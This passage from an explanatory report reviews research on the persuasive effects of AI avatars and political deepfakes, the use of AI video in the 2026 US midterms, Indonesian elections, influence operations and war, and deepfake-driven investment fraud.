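The most useful comparison is between the avatar of an ordinary woman and the text chatbot, since neither had a famous identity and both had the same facts. The avatar's advantage was 0.40 choices (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). It could have come from the face, the voice, or people speaking instead of typing, because the experiment changed all three together. Participants also chose pictures of items such as soap without buying anything, which is easier than changing how they shop. Neither the avatars nor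 the chatbot made people more willing to donate part of a study bonus or share climate information.

Different instructions explain much of why the text chatbot had no effect here, whereas text conversations shifted policy attitudes by 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to persuade people with information. The shopping chatbot could bring up one comparison of refills, but otherwise gave figures only when people asked. The avatars therefore outperformed a rather restrained chatbot, and might not outperform one that argues hard. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn also mention an earlier system whose text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects.

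About two months later, 287 participants returned. Only the whale group still made significantly more low-packaging choices than people who had no conversation. It averaged 0.33 more of these choices than the other avatar groups, but the confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.66, so this doesn't prove the whale was better than the other avatars. Half of the original participants had dropped out, and some who returned had taken part in another session in between, so the result is an imperfect measure of how long the effect of one conversation lasts. No group's general attitudes to the environment were reliably different by then.

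One participant who had talked to the whale reported now thinking about refills with every purchase: "I didn't think it would stick with me but it did." Participants in other avatar groups told similar stories. A memorable character might remind people of the message when they face the same choice again, which could explain why the effect on choices outlasted the effect on attitudes, but the researchers didn't measure this.

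### Attention and reach

In most of these experiments, people were paid to watch, read or talk. Outside them, a persuader also needs people to pay attention. The average shift among everyone a message reaches is

share who pay attention × average shift among those people.

The table uses invented shares to show how much this matters. The text and video shifts come from Wittenberg and colleagues' political advertisements, again with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the conversation shift comes from Hackenburg and colleagues.

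| Format | Share who pay attention (invented) | Shift among them | Average shift among everyone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10% | 1.8 points | 0.18 points |
| Short video | 20% | 3.8 points | 0.75 points |
| AI conversation | 2% | 13 points | 0.26 points |

With these numbers, video shifts average opinion about four times as much as text, although it is only about twice as persuasive for someone who pays attention. Video also shifts average opinion more than the conversation does, even though the conversation has by far the strongest effect on each person who takes part. If 6% of people agreed to talk, however, the conversation would match video. The best format for a campaign depends heavily on how many people will stop to watch or agree to chat, which experiments with paid participants can't measure.

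## What does a fake video of a real person do to viewers' beliefs and trust?

A fake video of a politician can lead viewers to believe that the event it shows happened, think worse of the politician, or become less willing to trust genuine footage. These effects don't always occur together. In several experiments, viewers doubted a deepfake and still lowered their opinion of the person in it. But in a study that followed people for a week, most of the damage had faded by the end. Researchers still disagree about whether a video does more harm than the same lie in writing.

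### Believing that the event happened

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested a deepfake of an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. They made it with a professional actor and industry partners, and placed it among real stories in an imitation Facebook feed. Other participants heard the same scandal as audio, read it as text or watched an impersonator perform it as a skit. One further group saw a campaign attack advertisement, and another saw no fake news.

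WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an experiment with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who watched it, while the audio deceived 44% of listeners and the text 42% of readers. If the experiment's six groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for the difference between any two was roughly 4 points, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for video, but not a large one.

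The plausibility of the event seems to matter more. In a second task, the same people sorted eight news videos into real and fake. Only 21% spotted the fake clip in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted the one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation.

Information outside the footage also affects whether viewers believe it. Ching and colleagues describe an experiment in which a higher view count made a deepfake more credible. In another, people were more likely to accept deepfakes of politicians they considered trustworthy. A reputation for honesty may therefore make a fake easier to believe, even though it should make a fake confession more surprising.

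Some viewers later remember the invented event as if it had happened. The review includes two experiments on such false memories, one of which used film clips with the actors' faces replaced. In both, the deepfakes created false memories, but written descriptions were about as effective at creating them.

### Thinking worse of the person

Dobber, Metoui and colleagues made one of the first political deepfakes designed for an experiment (*Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, 2020). In October 2019 they showed 278 Dutch people either a real clip of a leading Christian Democrat or a version with a five-second fake part in which he seemed to joke about the crucifixion.

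On a scale from 1 to 7, viewers rated the politician 4.31 on average after the deepfake and 4.62 after the real clip, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The sample was barely large enough to detect an effect of that size. Ratings of his party did not differ reliably.

The researchers admitted that the politician's mouth in the deepfake sometimes moved like a ventriloquist's dummy. Yet when they asked 84 viewers why they found the video less than fully credible, only 12 mentioned possible manipulation. Many of the others said they distrusted the politician, or politics in general.

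The clearest fall was among non-religious viewers, from 4.62 to 4.15, although Dobber and colleagues had expected the joke to do the most damage among Christians. The researchers found a larger fall among Christians who prayed at least weekly and had voted for the party, but that comparison involved only 24 people, so it is weak evidence that campaigns can make deepfakes more damaging by choosing who sees them.

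A larger study, *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, used data from 2021 to measure how long the damage lasts. More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands answered three surveys within a week, according to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026). Some watched a genuine political speech. Others watched a deepfake in which the Democrat Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who had stormed the US Capitol, or in which the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacked immigrants.

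Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. Their wider political views did not change. Americans who watched the Pelosi video, for example, did not come to support the riot. Seeing it twice made Americans think even worse of her without making the video more believable. By the end of the week, viewers' opinions had mostly recovered in both countries. A deepfake released the day before a vote could therefore affect the result more than one released a month earlier, though the researchers did not measure votes.

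The damage was greatest among people who had already supported the politician. In Dobber and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who voted for the politician's party rated him almost the same after the deepfake (4.89) as after the real clip (4.95). Supporters may find it easier to excuse a tasteless joke than a speech that contradicts what they liked about the politician. Opponents of Pelosi and Buma also had little room to lower their ratings.

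Absurd deepfakes can do more harm than plausible ones. For *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), researchers showed 1,187 people in the same two countries deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. Viewers found the plausible version much more credible, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician. This weakens Lucas's argument in WashU's article that outrageous deepfakes are unlikely to cause scandals because people don't believe them.

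A video that most viewers doubt can still damage a politician's reputation, for at least two possible reasons. A minority of viewers may have believed it. If that minority were a fifth of viewers and each lowered their rating of the politician by 1.5 points, the average would fall by 0.3 points even if nobody else reacted. Viewers may also come to associate the politician with something unpleasant, whether or not they think it happened. The Pelosi and Buma study gives some support to the second explanation, because fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

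### Gaps in the research

Ching and colleagues reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2024, but these are a weak basis for firm conclusions. Only six compared deepfakes with another format. Two of these found deepfakes more vivid and credible than text, two found no advantage in credibility, and the other two were the experiments on false memories.

All 22 studies measured effects immediately, so they could have missed a possible "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message but forget why they dismissed it, and its influence grows over time. The Pelosi and Buma study is evidence against such an effect on reputations within a week, but one might take longer to appear.

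Another weakness is that only four of the 20 experiments in the review reported checking whether their deepfakes were credible enough to test the question. A convincing deepfake might have an effect even when a poor one does not. The studies of behaviour mostly measured whether people would share the video, and none examined how they voted.

The review also found no experiments on the effects of viewing deepfake pornography, although it made up 96% of deepfakes online by one 2019 estimate. Such videos can humiliate the people they show even when every viewer knows the videos are fake, so viewers' belief in a video is a poor measure of the harm to its victim.

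### Doubting genuine footage

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) describes how police accused a Pennsylvania woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. An officer had relied on his "naked eye" to judge the video. Forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation.

Ternovski and colleagues tested whether general warnings about deepfakes encourage such mistakes. In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some saw the original film and others saw a face-swapped version. Half of each group first read that computers can make people appear to say things they never said.

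The warning raised the share of viewers who thought the deepfake was fake from 24% to 35%. But it also made viewers more likely to think the real film was fake, and it did not help them tell the two apart.

The second experiment used a real 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect women's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 people in the analysis knew his party, so the promise could have surprised them. Although well meant, the warning made voters less willing to accept accurate information about Romney. Those who read it were again more likely to think the clip was fake, and it also affected which policies they associated with him.

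It is less certain that seeing a deepfake without any warning reduces trust. A British experiment in Ching and colleagues' review used a 2018 video in which a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Some of the 2,005 participants saw the whole video, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele supplied the voice, while others saw versions without this explanation. In each group, 15% to 17% believed that Obama had used the insult. But around 36% of those who did not see the explanation were unsure, compared with 27.5% of those who did.

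The people who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, but their uncertainty lowered trust by an estimated 0.015 points only, on a four-step scale. The experiment is better evidence that deepfakes confuse people than that they destroy trust in news.

People also doubt real footage selectively, depending on their politics. In the sorting task by Barari and colleagues, half of the Republicans but only 20% of the Democrats thought a genuine leaked clip of Obama hinting at a deal with Russia's president after the election was authentic. For a genuine clip of Trump urging Americans to be careful about COVID-19, the figures were 81% and 58%. People dismissed unwelcome news long before deepfakes, so these differences don't show that AI caused the doubt. But the possibility of a deepfake gives people a convenient reason to reject a recording.

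### The liar's dividend

Politicians can take advantage of that doubt. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine footage as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) also applies the term to true written stories, and reports five experiments testing it with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022.

Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In most of the experiments, the politician then either did not respond or made one of two false claims, which the researchers had written. In one claim, the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters. Two of the experiments used both text and video. The table shows, in standard deviations,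 how much the claims increased support for the politician in those two experiments compared with no response.

| Scandal and claim | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, "hard to know what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text, blaming opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video, "hard to know what is true" | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Video, blaming opponents | No reliable effect | 0.14 |

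In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw one of the false claims. Across the experiments that used text, the claims worked even among people from the opposing party, though less well than among those from the politician's own party.

Politicians were less able to lie about a video than about a text, perhaps because people think recordings are harder to fake. But the claims also differed in wording. The politician denied the story after a text but alleged a deepfake after a video, which implies that someone had made an effort to create one.

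The change in November 2022 could mean that the protection video offers is weakening. By then only 8% of participants had not heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in the first experiment. But the November experiment also took place just after an election, when voters may have been more partisan, and used participants from a different survey company. Both experiments preceded current video generators, which probably make it more plausible to call a recording fake.

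It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on talk of fake news, since a politician might do nearly as well with a simple false denial. In another of the five experiments, alleging misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, while a simple denial was not reliably better than an apology. However, the difference between the allegation and the denial was only 0.06 standard deviations and could be due to chance.

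The false claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with no response. Trust was already low, and each participant saw only one or two such claims, so the experiments can't rule out an effect from years of repetition. Schiff and colleagues also found that fact-checking can remove the politician's gain.

In an experiment by Hameleers and Marquart, accusations of misinformation or disinformation made a genuine video message less credible but did not change people's policy preferences. The effect on credibility lasted for three days. People found the accusation of misinformation more credible than the accusation of disinformation. Someone trying to discredit a genuine video may therefore be more convincing if they say it contains mistakes than if they say it was meant to deceive.

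### Are deepfakes worse than older forms of misinformation?

Sceptics argue that deepfakes add little to older techniques. Putting a false caption on a real photograph is free, and *Beyond Credibility* cites research showing that most visual disinformation is made without advanced technology. Realistic deepfakes designed to damage politicians are rare, according to Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* also argues that much of the popular fear is based on speculation.

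Several experiments support the sceptics. *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) found that neither deepfakes nor simpler fake videos were more credible than the same disinformation presented as text. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* tested homemade fakes of Irish politicians, including the deputy prime minister, Simon Harris. These fakes could deceive people but may have been no more effective than text, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*.

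Other studies suggest that video does more damage to reputations. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fake scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos substantially damaged reputations, but text-only versions did not. *Beyond Credibility* tested the same false message about one politician on 802 people, who saw it as a deepfake, a simpler edit or a real video in a false context. The deepfake and the simpler edit both misled people despite their low credibility, and the deepfake also harmed opinions of the politician. These results conflict with Barari and colleagues' finding about Warren, but not with their finding about belief, since a video can damage a reputation without convincing more people.

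Philosophers also disagree about what recordings do for a society. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, discusses Regina Rini's view that recordings are "epistemic backstops" for what people tell each other. A minister who knows that a meeting was recorded, for example, has a reason to describe it honestly, but that reason weakens if anyone can dismiss the recording as fake. Sorell replies that people can also check documents and other witnesses, and that a deepfake needs good timing and a share of the public's scattered attention to influence many people. Both points seem right for a presidential candidate, whom hundreds of journalists follow, but a private conversation may have no other witnesses.

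A forger can now make hundreds of fake videos cheaply, which is a common reason to expect more harm in future. False text is even cheaper to make, so this argument depends on video attracting more attention than written lies.

Realism is another reason, since many older deepfakes had obvious faults. The Pelosi and Buma videos used voice actors and had small visual glitches. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes were rated at least as credible as real clips. But even a perfect fake should be only about as convincing as a genuine recording. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, genuine political video was more believable than a transcript but barely more persuasive. If fake scandals follow the same pattern, better generators will make deepfakes only moderately more believable than text.

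Forgers can now target people with little public record, which may be the best reason for concern. Viewers could compare the fake videos of Pelosi and Buma with years of real speeches, but they would have no such record for a school principal or a town council candidate. In the essential-oils experiment, viewers who received no warning leaned towards believing a deepfake of an unknown politician was real, despite its strange message. No experiment here directly compared well-known and unknown targets, and people who know a local candidate personally might defend them.

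Such a candidate may also struggle to convince people that the video is fake. Schiff and colleagues point out that if politicians gain little by calling a real video fake, people may gain just as little by correctly calling a deepfake fake. A famous politician can at least ask a large party and the national press to repeat the denial.

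## How has AI video been used in politics and war, and has it changed votes?

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first American elections in which campaigns used AI video on a large scale. Republicans paid for most of it and then lost heavily, but an election result can't show whether the videos changed votes. Experiments with conventional political advertising are a better guide, and they usually find small or short-lived effects on votes.

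### Counting AI advertisements in the midterms

The best-known figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising. Its staff search for advertisements with an AI disclaimer, follow news reports about AI advertisements, and look for AI images and deepfakes in the television, streaming and online advertising they already monitor. They take their spending estimates from the tracking firm AdImpact. The table compares the count in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) with a later count of advertisements up to 11 October. The later figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

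| | 4 September | 11 October |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements found | 164 | 220 |
| Estimated spending | Just under $80 million | Over $137 million |
| Republican share of advertisements | 80% | 81% |
| Republican share of spending | 83% | 88% |
| Democratic share of advertisements | 11% | 12% |
| Share of advertisements without an AI disclaimer | 69% | 73% |

The Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI advertisements in the whole 2024 campaign. By late May of the 2026 campaign, it had found $19.7 million, equivalent to about 1% of spending on all advertising for Congress and state governorships at the time (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million and reported that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated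 groups.

These sums cover the cost of showing the advertisements, not making them. They average about $620,000 per advertisement in the October count, and they include the full cost of showing an advertisement even if AI generated only a shot of two people shaking hands.

The project describes its count as an underestimate, since AI images can be hard to recognise. Its search methods probably also distort the mix, because advertisements were easier to find if they ran in one of the 30 states with a disclaimer rule. The true share without a disclaimer may therefore be higher than 73%. Nearly half of the advertisements showed AI versions of real politicians, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which summarised a New York Times report. But deepfakes of politicians attract more press coverage than other AI images, so they may be less common among the AI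 advertisements that nobody noticed. Earlier trackers had similar trouble. A few months before the 2024 presidential election, four databases of AI content about elections each held fewer than 100 examples, according to Brookings.

Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, attributes the gap between the parties to their voters. He says Democratic candidates want AI regulated and would look hypocritical if they used it to fake an opponent, while Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably. Even so, in a poll quoted in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 22% of Republicans called AI mostly good and 27% mostly bad. Democrats also use AI. Candidates from both parties used it in advertisements during the Texas primaries, PolitiFact reported, and Democratic fund-raisers use it to draft emails within moments of a news event.

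### From stock footage to invented speech

The least controversial use of AI in campaign ads is to replace stock footage. Some candidates also used it to put themselves in fantasy scenes. Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman, and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, appeared as a gladiator in front of a cheering crowd. Both lost. Amos (2026) notes in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* that many such ads relied on humour and exaggeration.

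Attack ads can be just as absurd. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, had released at least 22 AI attack videos by mid-October. In one, Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, sell a "political delusion pill" with side effects such as "chronic wallet shrinkage". In a video from Ohio, an AI-generated Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate, turns up uninvited at a birthday party and eats the leftover cake. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) suggests that getting people to watch and share such videos may matter to campaigns as much as changing minds.

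Other advertisements showed things that could have happened. In a Michigan advertisement, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, Abdul El-Sayed, seemed to laugh at two cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". An Oklahoma group spent more than $200,000 on television time for an advertisement in which the Democratic candidate for governor posed cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Politicians often pose for photographs together, so this scene is harder to recognize as fake than Hochul selling pills, and the advertisement didn't disclose that it used AI.

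### The advertisements against James Talarico

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the campaign. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made an early video in which a deepfake of him read out social media posts he had written years before. The label "AI-generated" in the lower right corner was easy to miss, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*.

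The group Citizens for Sanity then posted six advertisements with AI content mocking Talarico. In one, he says that Jesus "was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past and warns them not to make eye contact. His opponent, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, later posted a video in which Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis in crayon to include six genders and adds a portrait of himself wearing a crown.

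The party committee's video is the hardest to judge. Talarico had written the posts, so voters who disliked them had learned something true about him. But the video made old text look like a speech to camera, and a viewer could easily think he had repeated it during the campaign. Citizens for Sanity, by contrast, made up the speech in its video. Few people would mistake Paxton's crayon scene for a real recording, but its invented monologue about God and gender could still mislead viewers about what Talarico believes.

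Talarico answered with advertisements of his own. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes one in which he walks through a warehouse full of television sets showing the attacks and denies that he belongs to the Chinese Communist Party or supports sex-change surgery for children. Another, about data centres, carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". The attacks therefore changed what he talked about, whether or not they affected his vote. Ridout had warned that candidates might have to spend their time correcting falsehoods instead of presenting their plans. In this race, the falsehoods also let Talarico present Paxton as someone who needed to lie.

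### Satire, cost and deception

Campaigners defend AI video partly because it is cheap and quick enough to meet their tight deadlines. The low cost matters most to small campaigns that couldn't otherwise afford video. A large campaign probably saves little compared with the hundreds of thousands of dollars it spends on airtime.

They can also point out that exaggeration is nothing new. In Lyndon Johnson's "Daisy" advertisement of 1964, a girl picks petals off a flower until a nuclear explosion fills the screen, implying that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, might start a nuclear war. Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants adds that AI disclaimers can make honest advertisements look untrustworthy. Her organisation wants to require disclaimers only on "deceptive" content.

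The comparison with "Daisy" works for the birthday cake but not for the "Celebrate 9/11" card. Johnson's advertisement made an unfair prediction about Goldwater without showing him do anything, whereas the El-Sayed video showed invented behaviour. Satire also depends on viewers recognising it, and they may not if a clip is reposted without its caption.

Voters mostly side with the critics. In a poll of 1,568 likely voters by the consultants' own foundation, 95% said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. About nine in ten called it "completely unacceptable" whether or not the video disclosed the use of AI. Even a campaign that cloned its own candidate's voice would offend 84% of them. But an advertisement can still influence people who disapprove of it. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the New York Times that the real problem was deception,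 which he called "a pretty good strategy".

### Why the election result can't settle the question

Talarico won, and Republicans lost at every level of the ballot. A few weeks later, National Public Radio published the confidently titled *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), in which Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

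However, the effect of the advertisements on Talarico's result is

his margin with the advertisements − his margin without them,

and nobody can observe the second number. Suppose he would have won by 6 points without them and won by 4 with them. The advertisements would then have cost him 2 points, which is a lot, even though he won. If he would have won by only 3 points without them, they would have backfired. His victory is compatible with either story.

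Comparing many candidates doesn't remove the problem. Groups tend to attack opponents who might win, so candidates targeted by deepfakes may do well because they were strong to begin with. Republicans also paid for about four-fifths of the AI advertisements in a bad year for their party, so AI advertising would be correlated with defeat even if every one of those advertisements had won votes.

Voters also saw many other advertisements. Advertisers spent over $112 million on the Texas Senate race between 8 and 27 September alone, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). That is nearly as much as all American campaigns had spent on AI advertisements by mid-October. Outside groups supplied 82.5% of the Texas money, and Paxton spent almost nothing.

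*Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers were more likely to prefer advertisements made by people. That preference doesn't settle whether AI video changes votes, because someone who dislikes an attack advertisement may still remember the accusation.

### What a good test would need

In a proper test, a campaign would randomly assign households or areas to see the AI advertisement, a filmed advertisement making the same claim, or something unrelated. The filmed version is needed to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the claim. Because ballots are secret, researchers would have to survey people about their votes or compare official results between areas.

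Such tests have to be very large. If about half of voters support each candidate, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* in vote share is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*²

For a difference of one percentage point (*d* = 0.01), this comes to about 39,000 people per group. Detecting a half-point difference between the AI and filmed versions would require about 157,000 per group. If only half of each group saw its advertisement, the average effect would halve and the test would need four times as many people.

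When a campaign hasn't randomised who sees its advertisements, researchers can compare similar towns on either side of an American television market's border, where people can see different advertisements. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) used this method, along with changes over time, to study elections from 2000 to 2018. It found that television advertising affected results, and much more in contests for lower offices than in presidential ones. The method is less useful for AI videos that spread online, because people on both sides of a border can see the same social media posts.

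### What experiments with conventional advertising found

In 2006, Texas Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers randomise when its television advertising started in different parts of the state and how heavily it ran. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, used interviews with about 1,000 voters a day to measure the results. The advertising strongly affected which candidate people preferred, but the effect soon disappeared. If AI advertisements work the same way, one shown months before the vote will matter much less than one shown in the last few days.

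Online advertising has produced weaker results. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports on an $8.9 million advertising programme against Donald Trump that ran for eight months in five closely contested states during the 2020 election. On average, the programme didn't change how many people voted. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the second figure could easily be due to chance. The experiment couldn't detect people switching sides because it used official records of who voted, which don't show whom they voted for.

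In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context…*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) used survey experiments to test 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points. Attack advertisements were about as effective as positive ones.

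Campaigns also run their own tests, but usually keep the results private. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, obtained one testing company's complete archive, covering 617 advertisements by 51 campaigns in 2018 and 2020. Some advertisements were noticeably more persuasive than others, but the usual theories about what works were poor at predicting which. A campaign that tests many versions can therefore gain an advantage over one that relies on its consultants' instincts. AI makes it cheap to produce those versions, but it does not make testing or airtime cheap.

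The 2016 average of 0.7 points is a reasonable starting guess for the effect of an AI advertisement. If 0.7% of all voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 1.4 points, enough to decide a very close race but not most others. A single advertisement would usually have a smaller effect, because many voters never see it and opponents respond. Deepfakes could have a larger effect than the average, since earlier experiments found that they can damage a politician's reputation even among viewers who doubt them, or a smaller one, since they risk a backlash that ordinary advertisements don't.

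Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), thinks AI is speeding up Americans' loss of faith in institutions that tell them what is true. Ridout also worries about voters who decide to believe nothing. An advertisement could contribute to this distrust without winning any votes, but measuring that effect would require following the same people over several elections.

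### A dead president's endorsement in Indonesia

Before Indonesia's 2024 elections, the Golkar party used AI to recreate Suharto, the dictator who ruled the country for three decades and died in 2008. In a video that the party's deputy chairman posted on X, the synthetic Suharto introduces himself, endorses Golkar's candidates and promises they will continue his "dream of Indonesia's progress". Soon afterwards, Michigan Public reported, Indonesians elected Suharto's former son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto, as president with Golkar's support.

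Most viewers would have known that Suharto was dead, so they were unlikely to think he had recorded the video recently. It appealed to them through his familiar face and nostalgia for his rule. But it still showed him endorsing people he never had the chance to assess. As in Texas, the election result is weak evidence that the video changed votes, because Prabowo had led the polls for months and voters who felt nostalgic about Suharto may have favoured him anyway.

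### State-linked operations

Foreign governments have also used AI in elections, but producing many fakes doesn't necessarily mean reaching many people. The Social Science Research Council lists Russian attempts to interfere in the 2024 US election with generative AI and concludes that AI did not affect the outcome. Such a conclusion is easier to defend when few people saw the material, and much harder to defend for the 2026 advertisements, which were backed by well over $100 million.

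One pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, produced far more content with the help of AI. In *Operation Overload*, CheckFirst and Reset Tech (2025) counted 587 pieces of the campaign's content between September 2024 and May 2025, compared with 230 between July 2023 and June 2024. The content included videos, images and fake websites, and most of the newer items involved AI. In one video, a French academic seemed to urge Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party AfD. The makers had taken real footage of her from her university's YouTube channel and replaced her words with a cloned voice. The campaign also emails its fakes to journalists and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, which wastes their time and may bring the fakes extra publicity. These counts do not show whether the campaign changed any German votes.

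### Synthetic footage of war

When a war starts, people want to see events that no one has filmed. During the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users posted AI-generated videos of missile damage in Tel Aviv and of crashed Israeli jets. The three most popular fake videos that BBC Verify found had more than 100 million views combined, according to *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* (2025). Some fakes were made without AI, including a clip of a jet being shot down that came from a flight simulator game.

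Views are a weak measure of belief because they can include people who scroll past, watch twice or laugh at a fake. But they give people a reason to post such videos. One pro-Iranian account with no apparent link to Iran's government doubled its following on X to 1.4 million in under a week. An account that large can earn money or influence even if its audience doesn't believe every clip, so false war footage can spread widely without any state directing it.

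A state probably did direct one operation during that war. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government (*We Say You Want a Revolution*, 2025). The researchers concluded that the network was most likely run by an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one. On 23 June, while Israel was bombing Evin Prison in Tehran, the network posted a video that seemed to show the explosion at the prison's entrance. The researchers judged the video to be AI-generated, and its timing suggested that someone had known about the attack in advance.

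The fake was hard to dismiss because the bombing was real, and news organisations shared it before experts raised doubts. The network's other posts attracted little genuine engagement, although some reached tens of thousands of views. There is no evidence that the operation persuaded Iranians to revolt.

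## How is AI video used for fraud and deceptive selling?

Most frauds that use AI video add a trusted face to an old scheme, such as a fake trading platform, a worthless remedy or an urgent request for money. Fraudsters need to convince far fewer people than a political campaign does. Americans who reported AI-related investment fraud in 2025 lost about $145,000 each on average, according to figures in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). If an advertisement reaches 20,000 people and one of them loses that much, the fraudster takes in more than $7 per viewer, far more than an advertisement normally costs per viewer. A video can therefore be very profitable even if its effect on the average viewer is too small for an experiment to detect.

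### Fake investment endorsements

A businessman in Kozhikode, India, watched a deepfake of the country's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and then sent fraudsters about 14.5 million rupees (very roughly $150,000) in 30 payments. CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software, says in *Deepfake Video Scam* (2026) that small early payments in such schemes seem to grow, which encourages victims to send more. The fraudsters later demand fees for withdrawals. The minister's authority matters most before the first payment, since the victim then keeps paying in large part because of the apparent profits.

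Scammers can use famous investors in the same way. In June 2025, a coalition of attorneys general complained to Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, about advertisements that used images of Warren Buffett, Elon Musk and others without permission, MyKeeneNow reported. People who clicked ended up in WhatsApp groups that promoted "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which fraudsters promote a stock they own to raise its price, then sell it. The groups add social proof, because newcomers see other apparent investors following the same advice. Scammers increasingly use deepfakes in such schemes too, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns Californians of Investment Scams* (2026).

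In one unusually well-documented campaign of this type, Facebook and Instagram advertisements led people into WhatsApp groups whose China-based organisers posed as American investment advisers and steered members into buying a Chinese stock at vastly inflated prices. In March 2025 prosecutors in Illinois announced that the FBI had seized $214 million of the proceeds. They charged seven people from Taiwan and Malaysia, who were still believed to be at large that December. Meta told Reuters it had removed thousands of accounts involved in the scheme. Reuters' account of the case, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, doesn't mention AI video, so fraudsters can apparently make very large sums this way without it.

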